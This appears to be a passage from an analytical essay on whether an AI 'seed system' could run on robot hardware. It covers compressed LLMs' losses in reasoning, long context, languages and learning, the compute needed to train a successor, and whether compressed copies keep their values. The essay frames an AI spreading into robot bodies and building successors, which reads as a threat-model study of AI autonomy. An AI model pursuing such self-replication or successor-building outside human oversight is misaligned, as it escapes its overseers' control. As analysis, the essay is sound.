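von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, tested seven compression methods on more than 40 sets of tasks. The table shows how much of the original score several compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B kept.

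| Version | Knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, AWQ | 99.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 99.9% | 81.2% | 89.4% |
| Half of the weights removed | 83.7% | 40.2% | 73.0% |
| Narrowed, then distilled | 95.1% | 61.4% | 44.7% |

The pruned model in the third row had no further training, whereas VibeThinker-3B was trained specifically to reason. This difference may explain why the pruned model's result seems to contradict the evidence that small models can reason well while knowing few facts.

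The tests also differ in how much a model can score by guessing. The knowledge tests are multiple-choice, and a model that guessed every answer on MMLU would score 25%, which is 41% of the original model's 61.4%. Guessing on the maths problems would score close to zero. The real difference between lost knowledge and lost reasoning is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

Some of the loss is avoidable. Pruning methods run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to decide which weights matter. When von Rad and colleagues used samples of reasoning, the pruned models' reasoning scores rose by up to 50%. A developer can protect an ability this way, but has to know in advance that the robot will need it.

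Long texts are another weak point. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested models on finding facts hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, writing long answers, and reasoning about whole novels. At 8 bits, models lost less than one percentage point on average across all the tasks. With three 4-bit methods, they lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points.

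Individual models can also differ widely from these averages. With the worst of the 4-bit methods, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points when searching long texts in 26 languages, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of about the same size, gained 0.6 points. A developer can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

If a robot keeps one camera frame a second and each frame takes up 100 tokens, it would reach 128,000 tokens in about 21 minutes. It could store summaries instead of frames, but it would then have to decide what to leave out.

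Mekala and colleagues found that 4-bit models lost more accuracy in other languages than in English, though the losses were not always largest in the least common languages. With the worst method, accuracy fell 14 points in widely used languages other than English and 8.4 points in four less common ones, including Swahili and Tamil.

*Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) reports that 4-bit and 8-bit models largely kept their accuracy in Arabic and Indian languages, but heavy pruning did serious damage. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) compares uncommon languages to other rare features of training data. This comparison fits the pattern Hooker and colleagues found in images.

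The model could shrink much further if the robot needed only one language and a few skills. In *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages*, Gurgurov, Gregor and colleagues (2025) shrank models by up to 92% by limiting each to a single language. The models lost only 2 to 10% of their performance on four narrow tasks, such as sorting texts by topic. But they could no longer work in other languages, and a human-level robot would need far more than four skills of this kind.

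### Does learning need spare capacity?

A compressed model may do its present work well but learn new things more slowly. Byrnes argues this in a June 2024 correction to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He had first estimated how much storage a brain needs from the amount of useful information in it, but later decided that a learning system needs a lot of extra storage.

In his picture, a small part of a large network holds its current beliefs about the world. The rest keeps track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses, almost all of them false, in case evidence for one builds up. Suppose a household robot loads the dishwasher and the dishes keep coming out dirty. The network may already contain a very weak hypothesis that a tall pan is blocking the spray arm, and each dirty load strengthens it a little. If compression has deleted that hypothesis because it had no effect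 on the robot's behaviour, the robot has to come up with the idea from nothing.

Byrnes thinks this explains why developers often get a better small model by training a large one and then compressing it. They can discard the weak hypotheses once the large model has finished learning. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training catches up with distillation if there is enough data, which only partly fits this explanation. Spare capacity may therefore matter most when data is scarce, as it often is for a robot, which may see a particular accident only once.

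A distilled model can still learn, since practice in a simulator improved LocalNav's planner after it had been trained to imitate Claude. This doesn't show whether a larger model would have learned more from the same practice. A direct test would train a large model and its compressed copy on the same new tasks, then compare how many examples each needed and how much each forgot.

Rounding is a more practical obstacle, because it erases small changes to the weights. The robot would have to either keep a more precise copy of the weights or leave the rounded weights alone and train a small set of additional ones. The second option takes little memory but limits how much the model can change.

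Byrnes considers learning during use essential for human-level AI, but the correction barely changed his estimate of the hardware needed. He guesses that the weak hypotheses matter in less than 1% of the brain's activity, and that a compact store of current beliefs is enough for the rest. If so, a robot could keep the compact store on board and send its experiences to a server, which would train the large model and return an updated small one.

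### Could a robot train its successor?

Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The table applies this formula to three training jobs on Jetson Thor, assuming that Thor runs nonstop at its full 250 trillion operations a second. The two larger jobs use 15 trillion tokens, the amount of text Meta used to train Llama 3.

| Job | Operations | Time on one Thor |
|---|---|---|
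| Adapt a 4-billion-parameter model with 500 examples of 10,000 tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 8 minutes |
| Train a 4-billion-parameter model from scratch | 3.6 × 10²³ | 46 years |
| Train a successor with 49 billion active parameters, like Mistral Large 4 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 560 years |

Real training would take several times longer, because chips rarely run near full speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, each about four times as fast as Thor, could do the largest job in about five days at full speed.

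Memory also limits training, because the computer has to store the proposed change to each weight and running averages of earlier changes, as well as the weights themselves. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter in total, so Thor could fully train a model with at most 8 billion parameters, even if it used all its memory. Training a successor with as many total parameters as Mistral Large 4 would take the memory of about 130 Thors.

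Finding a better design takes further computing. If a seed system tried 100 designs and spent 1% of a full training run on each, the search would take as much computing as the final training. That would take Thor another 560 years.

A successor that learned as efficiently as a person would change this estimate, but nobody knows how to build one. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computing as one year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate that the same ratio for AI is several hundred million. If the human ratio applied and 100 trillion operations a second were enough for a human-level mind, Thor could do 20 years' worth of learning in eight years.

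A robot could still make smaller improvements, such as adapting a small model to its home in an evening or writing software that catches its most common mistakes, as Dettmers did for his coding model. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a compressed copy could make only simpler improvements than the original could, because a less intelligent AI can understand only smaller parts of itself.

### Slower thoughts and fewer of them

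Long reasoning takes up memory as well as time. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and for every token each layer adds 2,048 numbers to the KV cache. At 16 bits per number, a text of 128,000 tokens requires

80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes × 128,000 ≈ 42 GB

The model's weights take up about 37 GB at 4.25 bits each, so the cache for one long text can be larger than the model. A second text of the same length would bring the total to 121 GB and leave almost no room on Thor for anything else.

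Reading the cache for every new token also slows the model down. On Thor, it could generate at most about seven tokens a second at the start of a text, but only about three and a half after 128,000 tokens. An answer of 100,000 tokens, roughly the limit Yan and colleagues set for their maths student model, would take at least five and a half hours.

Short trains of thought are much easier to run side by side, because they can share each pass through the weights. The caches for ten 2,000-token texts take up less than 7 GB in total, and Thor could generate about 62 tokens a second across all ten. A robot could therefore compare several short plans at once, but it couldn't run a large research project. A data centre can add GPUs until it has thousands of copies working on different parts of a problem.

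### Would the copy behave like the original?

Training also gives a model habits and values, such as obeying instructions, refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance. A compressed copy may lose some of these, even if it does well on tests of ability.

von Rad and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 8 bits with a method called SmoothQuant. The model kept 97% of its knowledge score, but its score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 79 to 57%. Two 4-bit methods that round only the weights did better, at 76 and 73%. The researchers also tested safety, privacy and other kinds of reliability, and concluded that good performance is no guarantee that a compressed model has kept them.

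Distillation changed behaviour more. Two student models with about half the original's parameters kept 92 to 95% of its knowledge score but less than half of its score for following instructions. On the bias test they scored 43 and 44%. Their developers may not have tried to pass on these behaviours, so another student could do better. But a student learns only from the examples it gets, and those can't show what the original would do in every situation.

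Compression can also make a model less likely to give a substantive answer. When Mekala and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for short biographies, 29% of its answers at full precision contained no checkable claim. With one 4-bit method, this rose to 52%. A robot that declined half its tasks would not be a faithful copy of the full model, although saying nothing is often safer than inventing a fact.

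A seed system could compare the copy with the original before using it. Dutta and colleagues recommend counting flips for this purpose, since the count closely tracks the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to possible answers. Rare differences take many tests to find:

highest plausible rate of differences ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a difference

By this rule, the system would need about 30,000 comparisons with no differences to show with 95% confidence that the copy makes a different choice less than once in 10,000 decisions. A robot that updates its plan three times a second makes 10,000 decisions in under an hour. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the robot will meet, and the rarest situations are the hardest to include.

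None of these studies tested whether a compressed model keeps the same goals while it controls a robot for days. Their results are a reason to expect some change, but they don't show how dangerous it would be.

### Comparing the three arrangements

A seed system can keep its original running in a data centre while it uses a robot. The original can then go on learning and building successors, so only the robot lacks these abilities, and only while the link is down. The table assumes that the robot has room for whatever it carries and that the remotely driven body has a good connection.

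| Possible loss | Full copy on board | Compressed copy on board | Remotely driven body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability in rare cases | No loss | More mistakes, which average scores may hide | No loss |
| Work with long texts | Same accuracy, but little memory for them | Lower accuracy with some 4-bit methods | No loss |
| Learning | Full capacity, but too little memory to train a large model | Probably less spare capacity; small updates need extra precision | The original learns from the robot's experience |
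| Building a successor | Centuries for a large model | Equally slow, with a weaker designer | Continues in the data centre |
| Speed and parallel thought | Very slow for a large model | Faster, but few long thoughts at once | Data-centre speed plus network delay |
| Original behaviour and values | Kept | Mostly similar, but needs testing | Kept |
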